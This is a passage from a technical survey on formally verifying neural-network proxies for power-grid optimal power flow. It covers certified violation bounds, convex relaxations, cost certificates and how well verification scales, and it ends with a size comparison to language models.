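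Lowering h from 71 to 68 MW removes the violation. At full load, plant B then produces 30.4 MW and the line carries 69.6 MW. But B sometimes produces more than it needs to. The excess is largest at a load of 70 MW, where it reaches 1.9 MW. If power from A costs $20 per megawatt-hour and power from B costs $50, that 1.9 MW adds $57 an hour to a dispatch that should cost $1,400. The average error in B's output falls from 1.26 to 0.91 MW.

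On a real AC grid, the bounds are too loose at the start for training to use them all at once. Giraud and colleagues train each voltage network, the design that predicts the voltage at every bus, in three phases:

- For the first 50 passes through the data, the loss contains only the prediction error and the penalties at sampled loads.
- From pass 50 to pass 300, it also contains the certified bounds on violations of the voltage and line-current limits.
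- From pass 300 to pass 1,000, it also contains the bounds for the generators' real and reactive power.

The order matters because power is a product of voltage and current. If each factor ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, the product ranges from 0.25 to 2.25. If training first narrows both factors to between 0.9 and 1.1, the product ranges from 0.81 to 1.21, and the bound on a generator's output becomes tight enough to be useful. In the last phase, the program recalculates these ranges every 50 passes. At pass 500, it also sets half of the network's weights to zero, which tightens the bounds further.

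### What the certified bounds establish

Giraud and colleagues tested four grids with 57 to 793 buses. They generated 55,000 load patterns for each, used 40,000 for training and 5,000 for the final test, and trained both designs with and without the worst-case penalties. They then computed the final bounds with the full α,β-CROWN verifier. These are the results for the voltage networks on the 793-bus grid, in per unit:

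| Limit | Worst of 5,000 tests, without penalties | Worst of 5,000 tests, with penalties | Certified bound, without penalties | Certified bound, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators' real power | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Generators' reactive power | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
| Voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The penalties also lowered the voltage networks' bounds on line-flow violations by at least a factor of seven on every grid, and to zero on the 57-bus grid. The power networks predict the generators' outputs directly, and the penalties lowered their bound on real-power violations by 44% to 89%.

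Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large AC-OPF proxies. By "verification" they mean that they bounded the possible violation of every limit, not that they showed the limits hold. On the 793-bus grid, the bound is above zero for every family of limits. Transmission operators typically keep voltages within about 5% or 10% of nominal. With a band of 0.95 to 1.05 pu, a violation of up to 0.35 pu means the voltage could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.40 pu, which is up to 140 kV outside the band on a 400 kV line. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may have to come down before widespread use.

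They are less worried about the generators, because an operator can cut any predicted output back to the plant's limit. That keeps the one plant within its limit, but another has to cover the shortfall, which makes the line flows and voltages different from those in the proof. The penalty also averages the bounds over all generators instead of targeting the largest. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator constraints had bounds below 0.5% of the plant's capacity, but one plant still had a bound of 10.8%.

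The mismatch between the loads a voltage network serves and the real ones has no certified bound, and on the 793-bus grid the penalties made it worse. The average match at individual loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for real power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Lines with very low reactance make the problem hard to avoid, because on a line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, a voltage error of 0.01 pu changes the calculated current by about 50 pu. A certificate for the voltage and line limits is therefore less useful if the network met those limits partly by serving the wrong loads.

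The penalties did little harm by other measures. Giraud and colleagues score each network on how close its costs are to a conventional solver's, and all networks scored at least 95.8%. The power networks' scores didn't change with the penalties, and the voltage networks' scores changed by at most two percentage points, in one case for the better. The speedups are unchanged because the penalties affect only training. Training time stayed about the same for the power networks but rose from 19.9 to 28.3 hours for the voltage network on the 793-bus grid.

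### Bad inputs and loose bounds

The gaps in the two studies have different causes. Venzke and colleagues' solver returned an actual load pattern with each worst case, so the networks can produce the 997.8 MW violation, subject to the earlier caveat about fixed neurons. But a certified bound in Giraud and colleagues' results may be far above any violation the network can produce.

The bound for the voltage network without penalties is 3,820 pu, or 382,000 MW on the usual base, about 29 times the 793-bus grid's nominal load. Giraud and colleagues attribute bounds this large to loose relaxations and to time limits that stopped the search early.

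The true worst case is between 0.75 and 3,820 pu for the network trained without penalties and between 0.76 and 4.66 pu for the one trained with them. These ranges overlap, so both networks could have the same worst case, say 3 pu. In the tests, the network with penalties did no better on real power and slightly worse on voltage and reactive power. The published figures therefore prove that the penalties made the network much easier to bound, but not that they improved its worst-case behaviour. The lower ceiling is still useful to an operator who has to rely on a proven limit, because the network without penalties might be just as safe but nobody could show it.

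A search for bad inputs could raise the lower end of the remaining range. The binary search already finds some counterexamples, but Giraud and colleagues report only its upper end. If the largest counterexample for the generators were 4 pu, most of the bound would be due to the network, and more computing time would hardly help. Improving the verifier would be more promising if a long search still found nothing above 0.76 pu.

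### What a clean test set proves

The power network with penalties on the 793-bus grid broke no limit on the generators' real power in 5,000 tests, but its certified bound on the violation is 4.11 pu, or 411 MW. Passing 5,000 random tests rules out a failure rate above about 0.06% with 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.0006)⁵⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. This requires the load patterns to be independent of one another, though the loads within a pattern can be correlated. With one dispatch every five minutes, a failure rate of 0.06% would mean about 63 failures a year.

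More tests would lower this limit. About 315,000 patterns without a failure would be enough to rule out more than one expected failure a year at the same confidence, and a fast proxy can easily evaluate that many. Sampling is a good way to show that failures are rare, provided that the samples resemble the demand the grid will have. More samples don't help if they all leave out an unusual weather pattern. The annual figure also doesn't show how failures are spread over the year. Demand changes little from one dispatch to the next, so 63 failures could be a single episode lasting five and a quarter hours.

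The certified bound adds a limit on how large a violation can be. If at most 0.06% of patterns cause a violation and none can exceed 411 MW, the average violation across all patterns is at most 0.25 MW. This limit depends on both the tests, which give it 95% confidence, and the certified bound, without which one extreme violation could push the average higher.

In the same 5,000 tests, however, this network exceeded line limits by up to 0.47 pu. The worst-case penalties couldn't cover line flows because Giraud and colleagues had no way to bound those flows for this design. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line violation in the tests was 1.20 pu without the penalties and 1.77 pu with them.

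### Shrinking the domain

Venzke and colleagues reduced the worst case without retraining the networks by computing it over a narrower range of loads, so the guarantee covers fewer conditions. When they narrowed the range from 60–100% to 68–92%, every worst case on the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell below 20% of its original value.

When loads are limited to 68 to 92 MW, the town proxy's worst overload is still 2.05 MW, or 84% of the original 2.45 MW. The proxy has a small, steady error that grows slowly with the load. On the larger grids, by contrast, most of the violation occurs near the edges of the domain, where the network has almost no nearby training data and has to extrapolate.

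The narrower domain excludes more than it seems to. Each load keeps 60% of its original range, so with 99 independent loads, the chance that a random pattern falls within all the new limits is 0.6⁹⁹, or about one in 10²². Practically every pattern that Venzke and colleagues sampled for the 118-bus grid has at least one load outside those limits. If real demand varied like that, the improved guarantee would almost never apply.

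They therefore recommend training on a wider domain than the operator needs. To guarantee the range from 60% to 100% with the same proportions, training would have to cover about 47% to 113%. Extending the lower end is easy, but above 100%, DC-OPF often had no solution to train the network on. How far the range can extend above 100% depends on the grid. In *PGLearn*, a public collection of OPF datasets, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) scaled up each grid's loads in steps of 10% until they reached an infeasible case. They could go up to 120% for the 118-bus grid, but only up to 100% for the 57- and 300-bus grids.

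Giraud and colleagues repeated the experiment for AC-OPF. For the power networks, nearly all bounds approached zero as the domain shrank, and the largest remaining bound was 5% of its original value. The voltage networks kept large bounds even on very small domains. Cutting 20 percentage points from each end of the load range leaves only one pattern, with every load at 80%. Running the network on that pattern gives the actual violation, so a bound well above it must be loose. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large bounds to the nonlinear formulas that convert predicted voltages into power and current.

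### Whether the worst demands are plausible

An operator could reasonably ignore a worst case whose demand pattern never occurs. If each load can vary independently, the possible patterns include some that may never occur, such as one district at its peak while the next is at its minimum. A proxy that fails only on such patterns may be safe in practice, and rejecting it would then give up its speed for no benefit.

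But some corners of the domain are ordinary. On a very cold evening, nearly every load may be close to its maximum at once. Sampling each load independently almost never produces this, because high and low loads cancel out. For 99 equal loads, each sampled uniformly between 60% and 100% of its maximum, the total is within 3.5 percentage points of 80% in about 99.7% of patterns. Klamkin and colleagues demonstrate this on a 1,354-bus grid and warn that networks trained on such data can be expected to work well only in a narrow range of total demand. A worst case at the edge of the domain could therefore be a peak hour missing from the training data.

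Unusual combinations of loads may also become more common. If thousands of electric-car chargers respond to the same price signal, one district's load can jump while the others stay the same. Past demand is then a poor guide to which combinations can occur.

Venzke and colleagues say that their worst inputs lie on the boundary of the domain, but not whether those inputs resemble demand on a cold evening or a mix of high and low loads that would rarely occur together. Giraud and colleagues sampled more realistically, with a correlation of 0.75 between loads. But their verifier still covered every combination of loads within the limits, because changing how often a pattern occurs in the data doesn't remove it from the domain.

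A better test would use a domain that excludes implausible combinations of loads. Klamkin and colleagues generate each load pattern by multiplying all loads by a common factor, then changing each by up to 20% at random. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) also combines a common factor with separate noise for each load in its tests of DC-OPF proxies on grids of up to 1,354 buses. A MILP verifier could encode either rule as linear constraints.

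How much this would help depends on the size of the random changes. With changes of up to 20%, one load could still be 1.5 times as high as another, relative to their reference values, compared with 1.67 times in the original domain, so most patchworks would remain. With changes of up to 5%, the ratio could be at most 1.11, which would exclude most patchworks but keep a cold evening in the domain. The guarantee would then depend on loads moving together that closely in practice.

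## What convex approximations make provable

Venzke and colleagues could compute exact worst cases for DC-OPF, whereas Giraud and colleagues obtained only upper bounds for AC-OPF, some of them very loose. Much of this difference comes from the equations, because the dispatches that satisfy the DC limits form a convex set and the operating points that satisfy the AC limits don't.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. At a load of 90 MW, the town can draw 70 MW from plant A and 20 MW from plant B, or 50 MW from A and 40 MW from B. The average of these dispatches, 60 MW from A and 30 MW from B, also meets the load and stays within the line limit, as does any mixture of the two. The same is true of every grid under the DC equations, because linear equations and inequalities that hold at two points also hold everywhere between them.

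When the constraints are convex, repairing a dispatch is well defined because every infeasible dispatch has exactly one nearest feasible dispatch, called its projection. (If two were equally near, the point halfway between them would be feasible and nearer.) At a load of 100 MW, the projection of the proxy's 72.45 and 27.55 MW is 70 and 30 MW. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024), in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, note that the few methods that guarantee feasible outputs from a neural network do so only for convex constraints. Satisfying nonconvex constraints is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

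Convexity also gives a solver a test for when to stop. If the cost function is convex and a cheaper dispatch exists anywhere in the set, moving straight towards it stays within the set and lowers the cost at once. So when no nearby dispatch in the set is cheaper, the solver has found the lowest cost overall. Finally, a convex problem has a dual, a second problem whose solutions are prices. Any valid set of prices gives a lower bound on the cost, and under mild conditions the best prices give the optimal cost exactly.

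### Where the AC equations break it

In the AC model, the voltage at a bus has a magnitude and an angle, so we can draw it as an arrow. Two voltages of magnitude 1, at +30 and −30 degrees, both have a horizontal component of 0.87, and their vertical components are 0.5 and −0.5. Their average has a horizontal component of 0.87 and no vertical component, so its magnitude is 0.87. If the lower voltage limit is 0.95, both voltages are allowed but their average isn't.

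The allowed voltages form a ring between circles of radius 0.95 and 1.05. The ring is not convex, because the line between two of its points can pass through the hole. The upper limit alone would give a full disc, which is convex. The hole can also make projection fail, because every point on the inner circle is equally near the centre, so the centre has no single nearest point to project to.

The power-balance equations cause further trouble. They set sums of products of voltages equal to the power entering or leaving each bus, so their solutions lie on a curved surface. A straight line between two points on that surface usually leaves it, so if we average the voltages of two valid AC operating points, power will generally no longer balance.

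### Approximations and relaxations

Approximation and relaxation both replace the original problem with a convex one, but they support different claims. An approximation such as DC-OPF replaces the true constraints with simpler, similar ones. Its solutions may violate the true equations, and its optimal cost may be higher or lower than the true optimum. A relaxation keeps every solution to the original constraints and adds others until the set is convex. Its optimal cost can't exceed the true optimum, so it gives a lower bound, but the grid may be physically unable to operate at the solution it finds. A relaxation can also prove that a load is impossible to serve, because if the larger set is empty, so is the original.

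Rafiei and Chevalier (2026), in *Activate the Dual Cones*, use a standard second-order cone relaxation, which Jabr developed. For a line between buses i and j, with voltage magnitudes vᵢ and vⱼ and an angle difference θ, it introduces these variables:

- wᵢ = vᵢ² and wⱼ = vⱼ²
- c = vᵢvⱼ cos θ
- s = vᵢvⱼ sin θ

The power flowing into each end of the line is linear in these variables. Only two nonconvex conditions remain, wᵢwⱼ = c² + s² and arctan(s/c) = θ. The relaxation changes the first to wᵢwⱼ ≥ c² + s², which describes a convex cone. Rafiei and Chevalier drop the second, so the angle differences around a loop no longer have to add up to zero.

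The two voltages at ±30 degrees show that the relaxation accepts points no real voltages could produce. Suppose bus j has a voltage of magnitude 1 at 0 degrees. Then c is 0.87 in both cases and s is 0.5 or −0.5, so c² + s² = 1, as it should be. At the midpoint, c is 0.87 and s is 0, so c² + s² is 0.75. The relaxation accepts this point, although two voltages of magnitude 1 with no angle difference must have c = 1. According to the flow formulas, a line with resistance would then draw power from both buses and deliver none. Wasting power usually costs money, so a solver that minimises cost tends to avoid such points, which helps explain why the relaxation is often nearly exact.

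The semidefinite relaxation is tighter. It arranges the products of all the voltages in one matrix and keeps a convex condition on the whole matrix, so it preserves relations that the line-by-line version loses. *CONICOPF* (2019) compares the two on standard test grids. The gap is the distance from the relaxation's lower bound up to the cost of a known dispatch, as a percentage of that cost:

| Test grid | Second-order cone gap | Semidefinite gap |
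|---|---|---|
| 3 buses | 1.32% | 0.39% |
| 5 buses | 14.54% | 5.22% |
| 30 buses (IEEE) | 18.84% | 0.00% |
| 57 buses | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| 73 buses | 0.03% | 0.00% |

On the 5-bus grid, the known dispatch costs $17,552 an hour. The second-order cone relaxation proves that no dispatch can cost less than about $15,000 an hour, and the semidefinite relaxation raises this bound to $16,636. The gap may mean that a cheaper dispatch exists or that the relaxation is loose. On the 73-bus grid, the semidefinite relaxation took 1.64 seconds and the second-order cone relaxation took 0.25. Rafiei and Chevalier note that semidefinite problems can require too much computation to be practical on grids with thousands of buses.

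### Why a DC dispatch always needs correcting

Baker's proof that no DC-OPF solution is AC feasible assumes that loads draw a fixed amount of power, at least one line carries power, lines have positive resistance and reactance, and the grid's admittance matrix is symmetric. Summing the DC balance equations over all buses cancels the line flows, because the power that leaves one end of a line all arrives at the other. Total generation therefore equals total load, which leaves no generation to cover the line losses that the AC equations include.

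The theorem holds however small the losses are, so it doesn't measure how wrong a DC dispatch is. In Baker's 5,000 simulated cases on a 14-bus grid, the difference in total generation increased with load. Baker also points out that no dispatch is physically infeasible. If operators send out a DC dispatch, power will still flow, but some plants will produce more than they were assigned. *Optimally Linearizing Power Flow Equations for Improved Power System Dispatch* (2025) models this by having automatic controls make each generator cover a fixed share of the mismatch. The resulting voltages and flows may fall outside their limits.

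Losses on a line grow roughly with the square of the flow. If the town's line loses 2 MW when 72 MW enters it, it loses 1.9 MW when 70 MW enters, so only 68.1 MW arrives. To meet a load of 100 MW, plant B must then produce 31.9 MW instead of 30. With A at $20 per megawatt-hour and B at $50, the dispatch costs $2,995 an hour, so DC-OPF's figure of $2,900 is about 3% too low.

Some market operators correct for this inside the linear model. *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow* (Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2021) explains that MISO, which runs a market in the central United States, uses loss factors, which estimate how total losses change with the power injected at each bus, starting from a recent operating point. The town's line loses 2.8% of the 72 MW entering it, but would lose about 5.6% of the next megawatt. On a 1,354-bus grid, plain DC-OPF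 underestimated the cost of the AC solution by 3.23%, while DC-OPF with loss factors overestimated it by 0.09%. Because the error can go in either direction, the cost of an approximation can't serve as a bound.

Loss factors don't supply the missing voltages and reactive power, so operators still need an AC calculation. According to *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (2025), a popular procedure is to solve DC-OPF and then run an AC power flow with the resulting generator outputs. If that reveals violations, operators may adjust transformers, switch lines, transfer power between areas, or solve DC-OPF again with tighter limits. Small changes to running plants may not be enough. In an example from *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025), DC-OPF assigns the entire load to one generator, and another that was off must start producing to make the dispatch AC feasible.

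Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, estimate the least correction that would be enough. They keep the outputs of most generators fixed, let a few change, and look for the smallest group that makes the AC equations solvable without cutting off any load. Voltages and reactive power can change freely. These are the averages over grids from the PGLib library, with costs relative to an accurate AC-OPF solution:

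| Starting point | Share of generating capacity that has to be adjustable | Extra cost after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DC-OPF | 15.6% | 1.10% |
| Second-order cone relaxation | 17.2% | 0.68% |
| Quadratic convex relaxation | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| AC-OPF solved to a loose tolerance | 6.1% | 0.42% |

Real corrections are likely to cost more, since operators follow rules of thumb and can't reset every voltage at will. But Johnson and Shin choose the group of adjustable generators heuristically, so a smaller group might sometimes be enough. On a 6,515-bus model of the French grid, the DC dispatch needed 152 adjustable generators and cost 1.95% more. The relaxations are useful for their bounds, but their dispatches need at least as much adjustment as DC-OPF's, even though the relaxations model losses and reactive power.

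Johnson and Shin didn't test neural networks, but a proxy that perfectly imitated DC-OPF would need the same corrections. These corrections weaken any proof about a DC proxy. If a verifier proves that the proxy's dispatches never overload a line, and the operator then changes the output of several plants, the proof doesn't cover the dispatch that the plants carry out.

### Certificates of cost

Lower bounds also help check a network's output. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* uses a second network to predict prices. In the town example, these prices were $48 for power and $28 for room on the line. In Tanneau and Van Hentenryck's method, Dual Lagrangian Learning, the network needs to predict only the first price, because a formula can supply the other.

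Suppose the load is 100 MW, A can supply between 0 and 70 MW, and B between 0 and 100 MW. Since A + B = 100, we can write the cost of any feasible dispatch with an arbitrary price y:

20A + 50B = 100y + (20 − y)A + (50 − y)B

Each of the last two terms is smallest at one end of its plant's range. With y = 48, the term for A is −28A, which is smallest at A = 70, and the term for B is 2B, which is smallest at B = 0. The cost therefore can't be below 4,800 − 1,960 = $2,840. The $28 for room on the line has appeared without a prediction. Other prices give other bounds:

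| Predicted price | Proven minimum cost per hour |
|---|---|
| $30 | $2,300 |
| $48 | $2,840 |
| $50 | $2,900 |
| $55 | $2,550 |

Every bound in the table is correct, and the one for $50 equals the true optimum. A bad prediction gives a weak bound but never a false one. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck prove that the same formula works for any convex problem whose variables all have finite limits. They train the network to make the bound as high as possible, so training doesn't need solved examples.

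In tests on problems from other fields, the method's bounds for linear problems about filling a limited capacity were on average between 0.07% and 1.93% below the optimum, and at most 3.31% below. For nonlinear production-planning problems, the average gap was never above 1.03%, but the largest single gap was 21.68%. A bound that weak would make a good dispatch look far too expensive to a grid operator and trigger an unnecessary call to the solver.

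A certificate of this kind proves that a dispatch is cheap, but not that it is safe. Suppose a proxy proposes 71 MW from A and 29 MW from B. This costs $2,870, only 1.1% above the proven minimum of $2,840, but it overloads the line by 1 MW. The town's proxy proposes 72.45 MW from A and 27.55 MW from B, which costs $2,826.50. No feasible dispatch can cost that little, so this one must break a limit. A cost check can expose some violations but can't rule them out, so the operator has to check the limits separately.

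For AC-OPF, the bound has to come from a relaxation. Every feasible AC dispatch also satisfies the relaxed constraints, so none can cost less than the relaxation's bound. *Optimization Learning* (2025) says that researchers first proposed networks that predict dual solutions for this purpose, using the second-order cone relaxation. Klamkin and colleagues' public datasets include dual solutions for both DC-OPF and this relaxation. Rafiei and Chevalier eliminate the conic constraints from the relaxation's dual and derive a function that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the AC cost. They tested their formulation on grids of 3 to 1,354 buses.

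The certificate can't be tighter than the relaxation allows, though. On the 5-bus grid, the second-order cone bound is $15,000, so even if a network found the $17,552 dispatch, we could prove only that this dispatch costs at most 17% more than the optimum.

### AC physics inside a verifier

A verifier can use a relaxation to find an upper bound on the largest violation. The relaxed set contains the original one, so its maximum is never lower. If the relaxed equations allow an overload of at most 5 MW, so do the true ones. An approximation that is not a relaxation gives no such guarantee, because its maximum may be too low.

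The real power at a bus is a sum of products of voltages and currents. To bound a product, Giraud and colleagues use McCormick envelopes. Suppose a verifier knows that x is at least x₀ and y is at least y₀. Then (x − x₀)(y − y₀) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ x₀y + y₀x − x₀y₀

The right side is linear, so the verifier can pass it through the network like any other linear bound. The other three combinations of the two ranges' endpoints give one more lower bound and two upper bounds.

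The error is largest when x and y are both in the middle of their ranges, where it is a quarter of the product of the ranges' widths. If a voltage component lies between 0.9 and 1.1 pu and a current component between 0 and 2 pu, the bound on their product can be off by 0.2 × 2 / 4 = 0.1 pu, or 10 MW on the usual 100 MVA base. Halving both ranges reduces this to 2.5 MW. This is why Giraud and colleagues' training narrows the ranges of the voltages and currents before addressing the generators' power.

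The envelope lets voltage and current vary independently, although the voltages determine the current. This can cause large errors on lines with very low reactance. On the low-reactance line described earlier, a voltage range of only 0.01 pu goes with a current range of 50 pu, so the error for one product can be 0.01 × 50 / 4 = 0.125 pu, or 12.5 MW.

Voltage limits need a different device, because a magnitude is the square root of a sum of squares. Write a for the larger of the two components, ignoring signs, and b for the smaller. Giraud and colleagues use these bounds on the magnitude:

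- It is at most a + 0.414b.
- It is at least a, and at least 0.707(a + b).

The formulas replace the circle with one octagon inside it and another outside it. The bounds are exact at 0 and 45 degrees and loosest halfway between. A voltage of magnitude 1 at 22.5 degrees has components of 0.92 and 0.38, and the formulas place its magnitude between 0.92 and 1.08. The voltage may deviate from nominal by only 5%, so these formulas alone couldn't prove that this voltage is acceptable. Giraud and colleagues use the formulas and the envelopes for training, where speed matters more. For the final proof, they apply α,β-CROWN, which splits the ranges, directly to the nonlinear equations.

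### Why it matters what the network predicts

All of these bounds require a formula that leads from the network's outputs to the limited quantity. Giraud and colleagues' two designs differ in how many of the limits have one:

| Quantity | Power network | Voltage network |
|---|---|---|
| Generators' real power | direct output | products of voltages and currents |
| Voltage at generators | direct output | magnitude formula |
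| Voltage elsewhere | only from the solver | magnitude formula |
| Generators' reactive power | only from the solver | products of voltages and currents |
| Line currents | only from the solver | linear in the voltages, then magnitude formula |

With the voltage network, the verifier can check every limit, and each check involves only part of the network. The current on a line depends on the voltages at its two ends, which the network represents with four outputs, so the verifier can ignore the other outputs and the neurons that affect only those.

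The neural network predicts only some of the voltages. An iterative solver computes the rest by correcting a first guess until power balances. Bounds can't be propagated through the solver, because the number of corrections depends on the load. Even among the outputs the network predicts directly, the slack generator's final output differs from the prediction because it has to cover the losses, and a bound on the prediction doesn't cover that difference.

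This is a limit of the present methods and may not be permanent. A verifier could ignore the solver's steps and search over all voltages that satisfy the power-flow equations for the predicted outputs. Giraud and colleagues say such formulations are computationally demanding. They plan to look instead for certified enclosures, regions that provably contain the solver's answer.

The voltage network is verifiable at the expense of serving slightly wrong loads. The same formulas could bound that error, which at a bus without a generator is the difference between the power the formulas give and the power consumers there draw.

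Convex equations make a proof easier, but they differ from the true equations, and the choice of method determines whether an engineer or the verifier has to account for the difference. In a proof about DC-OPF, the verifier computes an exact result for the approximate equations. More computation doesn't bring that result closer to the true one, so an engineer has to estimate the error and leave a margin. With a relaxation, the certified bound already accounts for the difference. It may be too high but is never too low, and splitting the ranges can tighten it. Relaxations are therefore the better basis for a safety guarantee, as long as the verifier has enough time to tighten them.

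## How large a network and grid can be verified

Splitting the ranges tightens a relaxation but leaves more pieces to bound, and in the worst case the number of pieces doubles with every neuron that can change state. Critics of guaranteed safe AI therefore expect verification to fail on large neural networks. Power-grid researchers have run into such limits since 2020, but often for reasons other than the size of the neural network.

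### Why no known method is fast in every case

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given linear limit. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

A proof of this kind shows how to rewrite a problem already known to be hard as the new one. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe SAT ReLU, a set of test problems for verifiers made by rewriting 3-SAT problems in this way. The task in 3-SAT is to set each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause in a list is true. A clause looks like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

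The network receives a number between 0 and 1 for each variable. Each clause can be encoded as one neuron, which computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) for the clause above. This is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable penalise values between 0 and 1, since max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero at both ends and positive in between. An input solves the 3-SAT problem if all the clause outputs and penalties are zero. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, even though the network has only one hidden layer.

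Running the network once on the offending input is enough to confirm a violation. A proof of safety, however, has to cover every combination of neuron states that the domain allows, and no known method keeps such proofs short in every case. But the theorem is about the networks that are hardest to verify, and a trained proxy may be much easier to verify.

### What makes a network expensive to verify

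The difficulty of verification depends less on the total number of neurons than on how many can change state within the domain. Judging by their samples, Venzke and colleagues had to leave only about 65 of the 150 neurons undecided on average. That reduces the number of combinations from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2⁶⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁹. This is still far too many to check one by one, so the solver relies on bounds that rule out most of them, many at a time.

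Two networks that compute the same function can differ in this respect. Relusplitter, a tool that supplies some of the competition's problems, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons can change state. For example, when the town's load is between 75 and 100 MW, the proxy's only neuron is always active, and B = 0.95(d − 71). We can also write this as

B = 13.3 + max(0, 0.95(d − 85)) − max(0, 0.95(85 − d))

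The dispatch is the same for every load in that range, but the verifier must now account for two neurons that change state at 85 MW.

The number of inputs matters when a verifier splits the input ranges instead of the neurons. Cutting each range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two inputs but 10⁹⁹ for the 99 loads of the 118-bus grid. Wider ranges also make verification harder, because more neurons can change state. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis point out that many competition verifiers are built for very small changes to an input, such as slightly altered images. A grid operator needs a guarantee for the full range of loads.

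Bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. Suppose one layer turns two numbers x and y, each between −1 and 1, into their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds those two and halves the result. This gives x again, which lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of the sum and the difference, both −2 to 2, so it returns −2 to 2. After ten such pairs of layers, the range is 1,024 times too wide. CROWN avoids this loss by working backwards through the network, but it still introduces an error at each neuron that can change state, and later layers can magnify that error. The networks in the main grid studies have only one to three hidden layers.

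### The record on power grids

On a laptop, Venzke and colleagues needed an average of 3.4 minutes per network to tighten the neurons' ranges and 1.4 minutes to find the worst violations. It was much harder to verify how far the same networks' dispatches could be from the optimal ones, or how much more they could cost. Answering both questions took 0.3 minutes on average on the four smallest grids and 25.6 minutes on the 118-bus grid. On the 162- and 300-bus grids, the solver had not finished after three hours.

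These networks all have 150 hidden neurons, so their size doesn't explain the difference. The optimality conditions have one binary variable for each lower and upper limit, for a total of 410 on the 118-bus grid and 936 on the 300-bus grid. The network itself adds far fewer.

A verifier can find the largest excess cost without encoding these optimality conditions. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* has the solver choose a load and any feasible dispatch to maximise the proxy's cost minus the cost of that dispatch. For any given load, this difference is largest when the second dispatch has the lowest possible cost, so maximising it also finds the optimal dispatch. The tests included a 1,354-bus grid, but they covered cost under the DC equations, not violations under the AC equations.

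For AC physics, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis chose a simpler task than OPF. Their networks predict power and currents from the voltages at all buses, and the verifier bounds the largest difference between these predictions and the values given by the true equations. The verifier relaxes both the neurons and the equations, then tightens the relaxation by multiplying pairs of constraints, as in a McCormick envelope. In one 14-bus example, 398 linear constraints give 158,404 products, too many to include. The method therefore solves the relaxed problem, adds the products that the solution violates most, and solves it again. In that example, after 32 products were added, about 2,500 others held without being added.

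They ran ten rounds of this and gave the solver Gurobi the same amount of time to work on the original problem. On the 200-bus grid, Gurobi's ceiling on the error in real power was on average 949 times as high as theirs. On the 118-bus grid, it was only 2.2 times as high for real power and slightly lower than theirs for reactive power. In one test on the 57-bus grid, Gurobi found the exact answer almost 100 times faster than their method because the quadratic part of that problem was convex. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on which limit the verifier checks, even for the same network and grid.

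Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis compare the two methods' ceilings but don't assess whether either is low enough for an operator to use. Each run on the 200-bus grid took about 40 minutes and bounded one of the network's 1,090 outputs. At that rate, bounding all of them in one direction would take about a month on one machine, although the buses they chose were probably among the hardest. They don't expect this type of relaxation to handle much larger grids.

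The AC-OPF benchmark on which GenBaB proved 22 of 23 properties is called ML4ACOPF. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed it for VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each network in it combines a proxy with formulas for the violations, because the competition's specification format could not express sines and cosines. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of the format handles nonlinear operations.

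Each ML4ACOPF question covers only changes around one load pattern with a known feasible solution, rather than the whole domain. The designers also adjusted the size of those changes and the permitted violation until a simple attack no longer found a counterexample. GenBaB's 22 proofs show that a verifier can handle AC equations attached to a network, but they don't show how often proxies are safe, because the designers screened out the easy failures.

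| Study | Equations | Grid | Network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and colleagues, violations | DC-OPF | 9–300 buses | 150 neurons | exact | about 5 minutes |
| Venzke and colleagues, distance from optimum and excess cost | DC-OPF | 9–118 buses | 150 neurons | exact | 0.3–25.6 minutes; unsolved after 3 hours on 162 and 300 buses |
| *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* | AC power flow | 14–200 buses | 25–100 neurons | upper bound | 12 seconds to 43 minutes per output |
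| ML4ACOPF in Ladner and colleagues | AC-OPF | 22–402 inputs, two per load | 4,000–680,000 parameters | yes or no, near one load pattern | limit of 10 minutes per question on average |
| Giraud and colleagues | AC-OPF | 57–793 buses | 225–750 neurons | upper bound | search limit of 100 or 300 seconds |

### Comparison with real grids and language models

The largest grid in the table has 793 buses. Chen and colleagues tested their repair layers on a grid of 30,000 buses, nearly 40 times as many, and Donnot and colleagues' benchmark goes up to 70,000. The problem is not solved even at 793 buses, because the certified bound for that grid still allows voltages far outside their limits.

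The voltage network for that grid has 1,006 inputs, 750 hidden neurons and 1,586 outputs, which makes about 775,000 parameters before training sets half of the weights to zero. A small language model has a few billion parameters, thousands of times as many. Kimi K2, an open model Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, more than a million times as many.

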